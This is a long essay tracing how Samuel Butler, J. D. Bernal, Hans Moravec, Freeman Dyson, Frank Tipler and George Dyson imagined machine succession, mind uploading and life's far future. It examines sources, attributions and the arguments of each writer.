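Moravec does not name Butler, Bernal, Clarke or Jastrow, whom other futurists presented as forerunners, in his *Analog* article, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* or *The Age of Robots*. The *Analog* article has a long, mostly zoological reference list, with books on dolphins and octopuses, many *Scientific American* articles, and a *Nova* film about a chimpanzee who learned sign language. The Clark it lists is W. E. Le Gros Clark, who wrote a history of the primates, not Arthur C. Clarke. The article credits John von Neumann and Alan Turing with the early hope of thinking machines, and takes its space colonies from the physicist Gerard O'Neill. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* names much the same people. *The Age of Robots* adds Asimov and James Albus, an engineer who had suggested giving every citizen stock in automated industries.

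Moravec's earliest essays don't mention Jastrow, whose *The Enchanted Loom* had not yet been published. Moravec was first to publish the ideas of mind transfer, the replacement of flesh by electronics and the spread of machine minds between the stars, so if either man borrowed these from the other's book or article, Jastrow borrowed them from Moravec. The resemblance alone doesn't show that he did.

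This finding covers only the essays. Moravec may still have cited any of the four in *Mind Children* or *Robot*, so a claim that he never did would require checking the notes, bibliographies and indexes of both books. The identifiable writers he draws on in *Mind Children* are Cairns-Smith and Dawkins. He borrowed a mechanism from one and a metaphor from the other, but both wrote about biology, and neither had predicted that machines would replace us.

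Moravec may well have met the idea of machine successors in fiction, since he published in *Analog* and in paperback science-fiction anthologies, and wrote a piece for *Omni* with the novelist Frederik Pohl. But his argument for succession rests on a price curve and a theory of evolution, and doesn't depend on Butler or anyone else having foreseen it.

### Butler without the alarm

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) opens its survey of early writing on evolving machines with Butler, whose ideas closely resemble Moravec's in places. Butler's professor in *Erewhon* thought competition would force manufacturers to keep improving their machines, and Moravec says it will force nations and space colonies to do so. Both men expect machines to need human help with reproduction at first and later to manage without it. Both also promise that people will live comfortably once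 machines are dominant, as domestic animals in Butler's account and as pensioners in Moravec's.

Moravec disagrees with Cellarius and the professor about what to do. The professor refused to answer the argument that humans would live comfortably after machines took over. Moravec believes that argument, and his retirement plan works it out in detail. Cellarius wanted every machine destroyed, whereas Moravec considers holding the machines back the nearest thing to suicide.

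Moravec often jokes. He lists "speculative writing" among the dubious occupations that prosperity supports, and he ends one prediction that our descendants will inherit the universe with "Barring prior claims". Unlike Butler's jokes, these are just for fun and don't cast doubt on the thesis.

Moravec replaces Butler's alarm with pride mostly by describing robots as children. Where Butler wrote of successors, Moravec writes of "mind children", describes the machines of his day as newborns in need of parental care, and treats human resentment of them as a parent's failure to let go. Parents do expect their children to outlive them, and most want them to, but parents would die of old age even if they had no children. A species has no fixed lifespan, and if robots displaced humanity, they would be the cause of its death.

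### Can a pattern do without a body?

Bernal had imagined a brain in a cylinder, linked to others and slowly replaced by something better made. Moravec considered the first step, putting living brains into manufactured bodies, and saw some merit in it, but rejected it because the brain's intelligence would stay fixed while machines kept improving. In his own scenario, a surgeon replaces the brain in a single operation. Both futures include compound minds that share memories, a new form of life that leaves for space, and some risk to the people who stay behind. Bernal, however, made altered humans the main line of descent, while Moravec made robots the heirs in any case, though people could join them if they acted soon enough.

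Uploading can save a person's life only if a person can survive a change of material. Moravec held a view he called pattern-identity, in which a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, whatever material supports them, so a copy that preserves the pattern preserves the person. He had put it more bluntly in the 1970s, writing that "the essence of you is an information packet".

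The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles took the surgeon's operation as a starting point for *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She objects that information is never free of a body. Moravec can agree if this means that a pattern always needs something to carry it. His uploaded minds run on computers, and even the traveller he sends to a neutron star has a robot body waiting there. He would say that the body is replaceable and that he never claimed it was unnecessary.

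The objection is harder to answer if the particular body matters, so that a mind formed by hands, hunger and a certain size would not be the same mind without them. Moravec's own research supports Hayles here. In *Mind Children* he calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because it rests on a billion years of learned skill in sensing and moving. If so, most of what the surgeon must copy is knowledge about a body the patient is about to give up. Moravec's best reply is that the simulation copies both the reasoning and the skills beneath it, and that people already keep their identity through artificial limbs and failing eyes. This makes a gradual change of body fairly plausible. It helps less with the later stages, where the mind runs a thousand times faster, trades its memories and merges with a squid, because by then the pattern is also lost, and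 on the pattern view the person is lost with it.

Pressing the button doesn't settle the question either. The surgeon has built the simulated clump to send the same signals as the real one, so the rest of the brain responds the same way whichever is connected, and the patient reports no difference. A patient whose experience was fading would give the same report. The test shows that the program does what the neurons did. Moravec thinks there is nothing more to show, but the test gives no evidence against the view that a mind involves something more.

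The first prominent reviewer of *Mind Children*, the poet and novelist Leithauser (1989), took the title of his *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, from a remark Moravec made about himself. He found the book "thought-provoking on every page" and was impressed by how honestly it described the difficulty of getting a robot across a room. But he noticed an unsupported step in the argument. Moravec proposes that a robot should receive two kinds of message, one for success and one for danger, and says he will call them 'pleasure' and 'pain'. A little later he drops the quotation marks and describes the robot as having a character and feeling shy of people. Leithauser thought Moravec had simply assumed that a mind is a kind of machine, and had passed over the most important dispute in the field.

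Leithauser also suggested that even a perfect copy might not be human if it were immortal, because the expectation of death shapes so much of human life. He wrote that "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct", and wondered what *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* could mean to readers who did not expect to die. Moravec might accept this cheerfully, since he calls us uncomfortable half-breeds of biology and culture and looks forward to the two separating. Yet Leithauser, though a sceptic, was also drawn to Moravec's argument. He asked whether, once we grant that machines can duplicate a mind, it isn't inevitable that they will, which is the same leap from possible to inevitable that Moravec makes.

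### A visitor to the laboratory

Paul Fernhout spent nine months in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*. A researcher on the staff told him forcefully that intelligent robots would replace humanity within about fifty years. Fernhout was frightened that the man thought this a good thing, was working as hard as he could to bring it about, and was skilled enough to have some chance of success. In *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, Fernhout (2008) posted the answer he had written around 1992, when he was a graduate student in ecology and evolution.

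Fernhout answered with the example of the hydra. Moravec had placed a creature like it near the root of his tree of intelligence, a billion years below the computers at the top, but Fernhout pointed out that the hydra is still here. It has no brain, breeds quickly when food is plentiful, shrinks when food is scarce, and evolves resistance when people try to poison it with cadmium. A large brain would only burden it. He concluded that "Intelligence is not adaptiveness", and that talk of obsolescence treats evolution as a ladder on which each rung replaces the one below. New species often branch off from old ones without ending them, and a parent species may outlast its offspring.

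This is a good objection to the idea that succession follows from the history of life, but it doesn't answer Moravec's narrower claim, made in 1978, that intelligent machines threaten us as "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". People don't compete with hydras for jobs, land or electricity, and Fernhout conceded that the niches of humans and machines might overlap far more. He argued instead that the machines' world would be large enough to leave room for people, and humanity survives in both his worst and best cases. In the worst, people in the year 10,000 live in the gaps of a vast machine civilisation much as cockroaches live in cities, multiplying as it grows because the machines have more interesting things to do than exterminate them. In the best, people build self-reproducing space habitats that look after them, and come to terms with the rogue machines they cannot get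 rid of.

Fernhout had left robotics in 1988, after presenting a simulation of simple but vicious self-replicating robots at a conference. He explained there that vicious robots were easy to make and cooperative ones much harder, and a man from the Army, which was co-sponsoring the event, patted him on the back and told him to keep up the good work. He stopped working on the code and turned to organic farming, solar energy and other things. In the essay of about 1992 he was thinking of going back, since he wanted the cooperative robots to exist and thought that letting events take their course might cause more suffering. He had allowed 5,000 or even 500,000 years for machines like Moravec's to arrive, but when he posted the essay in 2008 he cut that to fifty years, or perhaps twenty. He credited Moravec with explaining the change by pointing out that AI researchers had been stuck for decades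 with computers that ran about a million instructions a second.

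## J. D. Bernal in the writings of Freeman Dyson, Ed Regis and Frank Tipler

Moravec did not name Bernal in his early essays, although his uploaded minds resemble Bernal's. The physicist Freeman Dyson, father of George Dyson, wrote about Bernal at length. He had made his reputation in quantum theory and then helped to design a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions. In 1972 Birkbeck College in London invited him to give its annual Bernal Lecture. Dyson (1972) borrowed the title of Bernal's 1929 essay, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, and used the essay as a starting point for his own predictions.

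Birkbeck printed the lecture privately. A year later it reached more readers as an appendix to a volume on extraterrestrial intelligence that Carl Sagan edited. In the mid-1980s Michael McNeil of the computer company 3Com posted the whole text to the space, biology and science fiction groups on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. People there were arguing about why nobody has seen aliens. People who had never read Bernal's essay could therefore learn about it from Dyson's summary, which left out a good deal.

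### What Dyson quotes

Dyson quotes Bernal's first sentence, about the future of desire and the future of fate, and says he knows no finer opening to a work of literature in English. He ends the lecture with Bernal's closing question of whether people should turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires or let their new powers change those desires. He also quotes Bernal's 1968 foreword to a new edition, in which Bernal called the double helix the greatest idea in all science. This suited Dyson, who wanted to give biology the role Bernal had given machinery.

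Dyson twice uses the line that ends Bernal's chapter on the flesh, where Bernal remarks that what he has described may be an end or a beginning, but "from here it is out of sight". In Bernal's essay, the line follows a passage where humanity gives up its bodies and perhaps turns into light. Dyson's summary of the chapter omits that passage, along with the brains joined into compound minds and the gradual replacement of brain tissue. It goes only as far as people replacing failing organs with artificial ones until they become "an intimate symbiosis of brain and machine". He later applies the same line to trees spreading through the Galaxy. Dyson admitted that his summary was crude, but his listeners could not have guessed that Bernal wrote those words about minds made of radiation.

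### Trees on comets

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal argued that space would suit mechanised people better than organic ones, because a person without most of the body would need less oxygen. Dyson shared the goal of settling space but proposed to reach it through biological engineering. He expected engineers to design microbes for oil refineries and sewage works, then release other artificial organisms to mine the sea and clean up waste, and finally grow trees on comets.

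Dyson estimated that billions of comets are loosely attached to the Sun, with a combined surface area at least a thousand times that of the Earth. They have water, carbon and nitrogen, and lack only warmth and air. A tree could supply both if its leaves had a skin that blocked ultraviolet light, held in water, let in visible light and lost very little heat. Beyond Saturn, each leaf would also need a mirror to concentrate the weak sunlight. Gravity on a ten-mile comet is so weak that a tree could grow outwards for hundreds of miles. It would send its oxygen down to the roots, where people would live among the trunks.

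In this scheme Dyson alters the leaf but hardly changes the settlers. He thought genetic surgery on humans would eventually have an important part to play, but he saw strong arguments for a moratorium of a hundred years, or until biologists understood human genetics much better. Bernal expected a more drastic change, describing his scheme as a transformation of humanity that would create virtually a new species, or several.

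Dyson also predicted self-reproducing machines, following principles that the mathematician John von Neumann had sketched. A single "egg" machine with the right program would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. Dyson thought people might prefer to have corals and oysters do such work on Earth, because they would be quieter, so he placed the machines on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids. There they would be "obedient slaves", and their programs would always be under human control.

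Dyson doesn't explain how people would keep that control. If the machines copied themselves with errors over many generations, selection would favour the ones that copied fastest, whether or not they obeyed. Bernal had been just as confident. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes him as expecting artificial life to serve human activity. He would let it evolve freely only in experiments. Neither man predicted that a separate race of machines would replace us, since Bernal expected people to turn into machines themselves and Dyson expected people to own them.

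### The devil, the planners and the two humanities

Bernal held that people could leave the world and subdue the flesh only if they first expelled the devil in their own minds. Dyson reports that Bernal later admitted his chapter on the devil was the least satisfactory in the book. Dyson offers no remedy of his own, but he discusses disagreement about aims, shortage of money and fear of disaster as practical obstacles to great undertakings, with examples from Governor William Bradford's history of the Plymouth colony.

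The Pilgrims make a poor comparison for Bernal's purpose. Those who feared the voyage mostly wanted to reach America but doubted that they would survive. Many of the people Bernal had in mind would find life as a brain in a cylinder repugnant even if the operation were perfectly safe, so courage and money would not persuade them. Earlier in the lecture, Dyson acknowledges that Bernal's proposals go against deep human instincts, but by the end he discusses only how to carry out a project whose aim he takes to be good.

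Dyson rejects Bernal's politics. He says that Bernal hoped to defeat the devil through "socialist organization and applied psychology", whereas he would rely on qualities that have not changed since Bradford's time, such as courage, common sense and good humour. He wants people to preserve these qualities intact for centuries. His vision of the solar system reflects the same preference, with giant bureaucracies managing the machines near the Sun and small groups living as they please on the comets, out of reach of any government.

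For similar reasons, Dyson disliked the space colonies that Moravec had borrowed from Gerard O'Neill, Dyson's neighbour in Princeton. The historian McCray (2015), in *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists*, quotes a letter in which Dyson told O'Neill that his "standardized prefab communities" had a bureaucratic quality that repelled him. O'Neill's colonies were closer to Bernal's, which were hollow globes about ten miles across for twenty or thirty thousand people. One design drawn for a 1975 NASA study is called the Bernal Sphere, so space enthusiasts also kept Bernal's name in use for a shape.

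Dyson welcomes the possibility that humanity might split into two branches, which Bernal had called "the most unexpected, but not necessarily the most improbable" outcome. He credits Bernal with seeing that space is large enough for the two branches to separate without intolerable strife. He omits Bernal's darker suggestions that the altered branch might reduce the other's numbers or keep it in a zoo.

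In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), Dyson raised the number of future human species he imagined from two to a million. When McNeil posted the lecture, he put a passage from that book before it. Dyson writes there that some of these species will go mad, but that each will play God only locally, and that natural selection will limit the spread of insanity. This is comforting only if the insane species stay far from the others, and selection might well favour a species whose madness drove it to expand.

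### Minds without flesh

Dyson came closest to Bernal's radiating minds in a physics paper, *Time Without End* (Dyson, 1979), where he asked whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He wrote that the answer depends on whether consciousness requires a particular kind of matter or only a particular structure, and asked whether a copy of his brain made of different materials would think it was him. Calling himself a philosophical optimist, he assumed, without arguing for it, that structure was enough, which is close to the view Moravec later called pattern-identity. Life could then leave flesh and blood, and might end up as a cloud of charged dust grains that organises itself by electromagnetic forces.

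Dyson does not cite Bernal for this, and Bernal is not in the paper's reference list. He credits the black cloud to a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the sentient computer to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, although Čapek's robots are biochemical, not computers. He takes his closing quotation from *Daedalus*, an essay on the future of science by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. McCray (2015) reports in *Worldly Devils* that the essay came out in the same series of short books as Bernal's.

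Bernal had predicted that man would not be content to live as a parasite on the stars and would organise them for his own purposes. Dyson ends by saying that life and intelligence may succeed in moulding the universe to their own purposes. Dyson had lectured on Bernal only seven years earlier and may have been echoing him, but the phrase "own purposes" is too ordinary to prove it.

The paper turns what Bernal left out of sight into a calculation. Dyson supposes that someone copies a living creature exactly, multiplies all its energies by a factor λ, and multiplies the temperature of its surroundings by the same factor. His hypothesis is that the copy would be alive and would feel the same to itself, but would live at λ times the speed. A copy at half the temperature would think half as fast. The subjective time a creature has lived through is then

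u(t) = f ∫ θ(t) dt,

where θ is its temperature and f is a constant that gives a human being roughly one moment of consciousness per second. The creature uses energy at the rate

m = k f Q θ²,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and Q is the amount of information it processes in each moment, about 10²³ bits for a person. Halving the temperature therefore halves the speed of thought and cuts the power to a quarter.

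Life can't last forever just by cooling down. A creature has to radiate its waste heat, and the most it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature it can't get rid of its own heat, so it would have to stay above that limit, using energy at a steady rate until the supply ran out.

Dyson's solution is hibernation. A society would be awake for only a fraction g of the time, but its radiators would keep giving off heat while it slept. If g and the temperature θ both fall in proportion to t^(−α), subjective time grows as t^(1−2α), which is without limit if α is less than 1/2. Power falls as t^(−3α), so the total energy used is finite if α is more than 1/3. Any value between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore allows infinitely many thoughts for a finite amount of energy. Dyson chose 3/8 and found that a society as complex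 as present humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson admitted that no experiment could test the scaling hypothesis and that he had no idea what would serve as muscle, eye or brain at such temperatures. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms would also eventually fill up, so he suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more and more decimal places as the universe expanded. Even then, an immortal society could add to its permanent knowledge only very slowly.

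### Butterflies in the 1980s and 1990s

*Infinite in All Directions* (1988) grew out of the Gifford Lectures that Dyson gave in Aberdeen in 1985. He doesn't mention Bernal in his synopses of the lectures, which survive as the Gifford Lectures' *In Praise of Diversity* (1985). He names three directions for technology (computer-controlled manufacturing, genetic engineering and the spread of life beyond the Earth) and insists that people always matter more than machines. He ends with an image he credits to Dante, of human beings as worms born to become an angelic butterfly. Bernal had also compared humanity's future to an insect's metamorphosis.

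Dyson (1988) uses a butterfly again in *Infinite in All Directions* itself, where he writes that we can no more understand the thoughts of a mind that fills the universe than a Monarch butterfly can understand ours. He describes such a mind as expanding its "biological organization" far beyond the human scale, so he still imagines it as something grown. The New York Review of Books called him the favourite physicist of visionaries who wanted to colonise the solar system with "green" rather than "gray" technology.

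The visionaries seem to have valued Dyson's optimism as much as his physics. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, told Dyson in an interview some ten years later that the book's "cosmic optimism" had run completely counter to the culture of 1988. Dyson replied that anyone who had survived the 1930s could never take pessimism seriously. Bernal's essay was optimistic too, but he gave his scheme only about an even chance. Dyson was surer in 1972, when he called it inevitable that biologists would master the chemistry of life. By 1985 he was telling his Aberdeen audience that the future depends on what people do.

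Dyson did not come to support planning either. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), as *Doom Sooner or Later* in the London Review of Books describes it, he places his hopes in local solutions. He reminds people who want to impose global ones of William Blake's line that one law for the lion and the ox is tyranny. The remark clearly applies to Bernal, who had faith in scientific planning, but it also applies to many other people.

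### Clarke's praise

Bookbot's *J. D. Bernal Book order*, an online bookseller's page, attributes this sentence to Arthur C. Clarke: "The most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made." The page doesn't name the book Clarke meant or say where he wrote this. Bernal's 1929 essay is by far the most likely candidate, since his other well-known books deal with the history and social role of science. But the blurb is weak evidence that Clarke drew on Bernal, because it doesn't show which of Bernal's ideas he used.

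Clarke almost certainly wrote *Galactic gadgetry*, a review in Times Higher Education. The reviewer recalls persuading Haldane to speak to the British Interplanetary Society in April 1951, at very short notice, because Bernal had just let the society down. If Clarke was the reviewer, he had known of Bernal for at least seventeen years when he listed his precursors in *Playboy* without naming Bernal.

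Clarke could also have absorbed Bernal's ideas from fiction. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Bernal, J D*, science-fiction writers took ideas from the essay for decades, some without knowing it. Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the essay's influence in the preface to his novel *Star Maker* (1937).

### Regis, the Extropians and Tipler

Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) is a science writer's tour of people who hoped to freeze the dead, settle space and move minds into computers. Regis had good reason to mention Bernal, who had imagined space colonies and disembodied minds sixty years before, but the shared subjects don't establish that he did. Both ideas had living advocates by 1990, and Regis could have learned about the colonies from O'Neill and the minds from Moravec. A passage or an index entry would be needed to establish a citation,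 and a reference to a Bernal Sphere would credit Bernal with a space station rather than with disembodied minds.

The Extropians, a largely libertarian group that formed around the magazine *Extropy* in the late 1980s and later ran a mailing list, shared Bernal's hope of remaking the body but would have had little use for his socialism. Dyson had already separated the two in a 1972 lecture, which had been circulating online since before the magazine existed, so the Extropians could have picked up Bernal's hopes from Dyson without the politics. This is plausible, but only an issue of the magazine or a message on the list that named Bernal or the lecture would show that it happened.

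In *Time Without End*, Dyson cited a 1978 paper by the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow. Dyson saw no hope for life in a universe that eventually collapses, and said that the thought of it gave him claustrophobia. As such a universe shrinks, its background radiation grows hotter, and living things must stay hotter than the radiation to shed their waste heat. They would think faster, but Dyson calculated that they would need infinite energy, and that clocks could never speed up enough to fit an infinite subjective time into the finite time left.

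In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler proposed instead that life could spread through a collapsing universe, draw unlimited energy from the collapse, and have infinitely many thoughts before the end. The minds of that time would bring back the dead by simulating them. He and Dyson both assumed that a mind could run on any suitable material, and they disagreed mainly about whether the energy would be available.

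Bernal had shared that assumption, and Tipler's minds resemble Bernal's more than Dyson's comet-dwellers do. But the resemblance is no evidence that Tipler had read Bernal's essay, because he could have found everything he needed in Dyson's paper, which does not mention Bernal. Bernal's devil, the fear that people might refuse the change, also has little place in Tipler's future, where the dead are brought back without being asked.

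## George Dyson: Butler and the evolution of computer networks

George Dyson, a kayak designer and the son of Freeman Dyson, grew up at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where John von Neumann's group had built one of the first electronic computers. In 1997 he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of computing named after Butler's 1863 letter. It drew on Butler at least as fully as any other 1990s book on machine succession.

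Edge's *George Dyson*, a profile on the website of the literary agent John Brockman, describes him as "a historian among futurists". In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a talk at Wake Forest University, Dyson (2000) recalled that his publishers had wanted the word "future" in his book's subtitle because it sells better than history. He refused, and the subtitle became *The Evolution of Global Intelligence*. He explained that he studies people who predicted the present because anyone insightful enough to do that may have seen a little further too. But a historian who collects old remarks that came true will make their authors look insightful unless he also counts the remarks that did not.

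### An intelligence nobody planned

Dyson argues that all intelligence is collective. A brain is intelligent although none of its neurons are. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) quotes his view that such intelligence arises without a master plan, "through the power of small mistakes". He thinks evolution works the same way. Members of a species carry different combinations of genes, so the species tries many possibilities at once and keeps what works. Dyson defines intelligence as efficient search, and by that definition evolution is intelligent, although it works too slowly for people to notice.

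Dyson then argues that the process has begun again in computers. Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, a set of excerpts from the book, relies on symbiogenesis, a theory that the Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky proposed in 1909. Merezhkovsky thought that complex organisms arose when simpler ones joined, as algae and fungi do in lichen. Dyson compares this to writing, where nobody would arrive at a book by trying combinations of letters, but words combine into sentences, and sentences into paragraphs and chapters.

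Dyson sees the same growth in software. Elementary instructions combined into subroutines, and subroutines into languages and operating systems. IBM shipped 6,000 lines of code with its model 650 computer in 1954, and nearly 400,000 instructions with the first release of OS/360 in 1966. Good programs increased sales of the machines that could run them, and machines tied to obsolete languages disappeared. Floppy disks and then the Internet carried code between machines ever faster. Dyson thinks an intelligence could emerge from this traffic without anybody designing it, and he counts people as part of it. The Net, he told Salon, "wouldn't function for a minute" without all the people at their desks.

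One objection is that people write software on purpose, whereas organisms reproduce themselves. Dyson answers with his father's hypothesis about the origin of life. Freeman Dyson suggested that life began twice, once with creatures that could metabolise but not copy themselves exactly, and once with molecules that could copy themselves but not metabolise. The molecules at first lived as parasites on the creatures. George Dyson compares computers to the metabolism and code to the molecules, so a program's dependence on a host makes it more like DNA.

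This deals with the dependence but not the purpose. A programmer changes code to achieve something, while a mutation has no aim. Dyson narrows this gap by claiming that natural evolution is less blind than Darwin's followers suppose. For that he needed Butler, as well as some evidence that evolution could happen inside a computer.

### Barricelli's numbers

Dyson found the evidence in the Institute's archives. Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician, arrived there in 1953 to test theories of evolution on von Neumann's machine. He set up a ring of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a number, and filled it with random numbers by drawing cards from a shuffled pack. In each generation, the numbers moved to new cells according to a rule that depended on the other numbers nearby. Barricelli chose the rule so that a number could reproduce only when different numbers were present.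 Another rule determined what happened when two numbers landed on the same cell.

Some numbers formed groups that reproduced together. These groups could repair themselves when Barricelli deleted some of their digits, and they sometimes crossed with one another. Mutations were much more common than crossings, but most of the new varieties that spread came from crossings. Barricelli concluded that mutation and selection alone could not explain evolution.

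The experiments also ran into problems. Single-number parasites overran the more complex groups until Barricelli changed the rules to stop them reproducing more than once a generation. In runs of more than 5,000 generations, one variety would fill the whole ring and evolution would stop. He restarted it by applying different rules in different regions and by swapping segments between parallel rings every 200 or 500 generations. Later he bred numbers that encoded moves in a simple board game called Tac-Tix. He estimated that they would need about 10,000 generations, or 80 hours on an IBM 704, to play as well as a human beginner. In 1963, on a larger computer in Manchester, they briefly reached that level but improved no further, which he blamed on limited computing time and program length.

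These results show that numbers under selection can form cooperating groups. They are weaker support for the idea that intelligence can arise without planning, because Barricelli stepped in whenever evolution stalled. Dyson himself remarks that Barricelli "played God, on a very small scale". He replies that the Internet now supplies the variety, since code there can move among many different machines.

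Barricelli warned readers against crediting his numbers with too many of the properties of living things, and said it made no sense to ask whether they were alive until somebody had defined the word. Dyson reports these warnings fairly, and also quotes Simen Gaure's remark that Barricelli balanced on a thin line between originality and being a crank. Sasaki (2009), in *review darwin among the machines*, calls Barricelli's theory that species evolve by symbiosis erroneous. Biologists accept, largely because of Lynn Margulis, that some parts of complex cells descend from free-living bacteria, but this doesn't make symbiosis the usual way species arise.

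### Butler the critic of Darwin

Dyson uses Butler's writings from 1863 to 1887. At Wake Forest, he introduced Butler as Darwin's most vocal critic. He said Butler was "sort of spoofing" Darwin's theory in the 1863 letter but was "actually quite serious". Butler had told Darwin nearly the opposite in 1872, when he called the idea of machine succession absurd.

Dyson's case for taking Butler seriously rests mostly on Butler's later biology. Butler came to believe that Darwin had "banished mind from the universe", a phrase Three Monkeys Online quotes, and that living things design themselves from within. Dyson read out an 1887 passage in which Butler argues that no outside power shapes us as a potter shapes clay, because the cunning in nature works "democratically within", and said he was making the same point. In *Luck, or Cunning?*, Butler's sentence goes on to place the cunning within the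 body, as life is within an animal or plant. Without those words, the idea is easier to apply to a computer network. Dyson has a partial defence, since Butler also thought the line between organic and inorganic arbitrary and was willing to treat every molecule as alive. But Butler was writing there about what bodies consist of, and made no forecast about engines.

In the excerpts, Dyson begins with a passage from *Unconscious Memory* (1880), in which Butler recalls asking himself whether living things might be only very complicated machines and, if so, why machines should not become complicated enough to be alive. Butler presents the question as sincere, but he was writing seventeen years later, after publishing a theory of heredity and quarrelling with Darwin, so his memory is poorer evidence of his mood in 1863 than the letter he wrote that year. He admired Darwin then, and nothing in the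 letter suggests that species think. Jonathan Weber, who reviewed the book in the Los Angeles Times' *Evolutionary Idea*, nevertheless describes the letter as extending Butler's idea of species-level intelligence from people to machines. This is an easy mistake for anyone who reads Butler's comedy alongside his later biology.

Weber quotes two passages from the letter, one expressing awe at the progress of machines and one warning that they gain ground on us every day, and joins them with an ellipsis. Margulis does the same in her 1998 Times Higher Education review, *Perfection in grenade throwing*. Most of Butler's letter lies between the two passages, including the jokes about Hamlet, household pets and sheep. There Butler also describes the watch as a "little animal" that descended from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Immediately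 after the warning, he declares the machines' victory certain and calls for their destruction. The writer Nicholas Carr, who knew the letter mainly from Dyson's quotations, calls the whole of it "strange and remarkable" on his blog, Rough Type.

Butler's call to destroy the machines doesn't appear in the passages that Dyson published on Edge or read out in 2000, or in those his reviewers quote. It may still appear in the book, and pages 24 to 26, which Osborne cites for the letter in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, would need checking before one could claim that Dyson dropped it. The call would fit badly with his thesis that machine intelligence grows out of the whole network, including its users, because the machines would then not be a separate enemy.

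### Partners, limbs or cells

Salon also quotes a sentence that Butler wrote in 1865. Butler says that hardly any mistake would be "more puerile" than to treat the machines of his day as individual animals, but he sees no objection in principle to a mechanical life so unlike ours that we would find it hard to think of it as life. The sentence almost certainly comes from "The Mechanical Creation", the enlarged version of the 1863 letter that he published in London. It is closer to Dyson's view than anything in the 1863 letter, because Dyson also expects an intelligence that we might fail to recognise.

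Salon's reviewer thinks that Butler's fear of enslavement "misses the point", since in Dyson's view people and machines could be partners. Butler had answered the fear himself in "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), where he argued that machines are extra limbs. Dyson also treats people and machines as parts of one whole, but his whole is a network in which a human being is something like a cell, rather than a human being who has acquired a railway train. People could therefore belong to a thriving network without having much say in it.

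Butler comes closest to this in *Erewhon*, where he compares people who build machines to the bee that fertilises clover. The professor finds this horrifying, but Dyson gives the similar example of lichen and treats such partnerships as the way life has always become more complex.

### The letter from Lunaticus

Dyson's boldest claim about Butler concerns a second letter from 1863, signed "Lunaticus", which Margulis quotes at length. The writer speaks for the machines and reveals their plan to exploit man's "besotted enthusiasm" until he has developed them fully and finds himself their slave. Turning to the telegraph, he says that machinery will have advanced considerably when people everywhere can perceive whatever they like anywhere else, instantly and cheaply. A sheep farmer in the back country will hear his wool sold in London and bargain with the buyer. He will sit in his hut and listen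 to Handel's *Israel in Egypt* at Exeter Hall, and beside the Rakaia river he will taste an ice that he is buying at the Italian opera. The writer calls this "the grand annihilation of time and place".

Dyson concludes that Butler foresaw a phenomenon "somewhere between mechanism and organism", which now exists as the World Wide Web. The wool sale and the concert are good guesses, and the low price is perhaps the best one, though the ice is a joke. But the farmer only uses the system, as he might use a better post office, and Butler doesn't hint in the passage that the connections themselves might come alive. That idea comes from the letter signed Cellarius, where machines form a new kingdom of nature, and Dyson has to combine the two letters to get an organism that resembles the Web. The conspiracy also fits awkwardly with his thesis, because in his account nobody plans the new intelligence,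 including the machines.

Butler may not have written the Lunaticus letter. In December 1960 J. B. Primrose wrote to the *Press* to ask when Butler's second article on machines had appeared. Below the letter, in *Butler and Mesopotamia* (Primrose, 1960), the editor pointed to a piece of 15 September 1863 headed "From Our Mad Correspondent", which, given the signature, is very probably the Lunaticus letter. The editor added that Joseph Jones, in *The Cradle of Erewhon*, thought there was "a strong likelihood" that Butler was the author. The style and subject make this plausible, but Butler did not list the piece in 1901 when he recalled his early pieces on machines. Reading the letter as Butler's prophecy of the Web therefore depends on attributing it to him as well as on interpreting it that way.

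### What the publisher had Butler predict

The publisher claims on the jacket of the 1997 edition that the book takes its title and outlook from Butler's letter. According to the publisher, Butler observed the beginnings of miniaturisation, self-reproduction and telecommunication among machines, and predicted that nature's intelligence was only temporarily subservient to technology and would resurface to reclaim our creations as her own. Brockman's introduction to the excerpts has almost the same sentence.

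The observations Dyson attributes to Butler are roughly accurate. Butler used the watch as an example of machines getting smaller and suggested that steam engines might one day mate. The remark on telecommunication comes from Lunaticus, not from the letter on which Dyson based his title. The prediction is harder to find in Butler. In the 1863 letter, machines take over from human beings, human interests drive their improvement, and nature doesn't reclaim anything. Butler later argued that there is intelligence throughout nature, but this was a theory of how organisms came to be, and he didn't forecast that this intelligence would take possession of machines.

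In a sentence that appears in the publisher's description of the British edition, Dyson writes that human beings, nature and machines are three players at one table, that he is "firmly on the side of nature", and that he suspects nature is on the side of the machines. He doesn't attribute this suspicion to Butler. Whoever wrote the jacket seems to have combined it with Butler's late biology and dated the result 1863. This made Butler seem more prescient, and it may have sold more books than Dyson's own description of the work to Salon as "a catalog of beginnings".

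Dyson's readers have confused him with Butler in other ways. *Global Intelligence*, by two students, Manvar and Zafuta (2011), credits Butler with a sentence that is almost certainly Dyson's, about Adam Smith's invisible hand building "a brainlike structure, perhaps a mind".

### Hobbes, Erasmus Darwin and Turing
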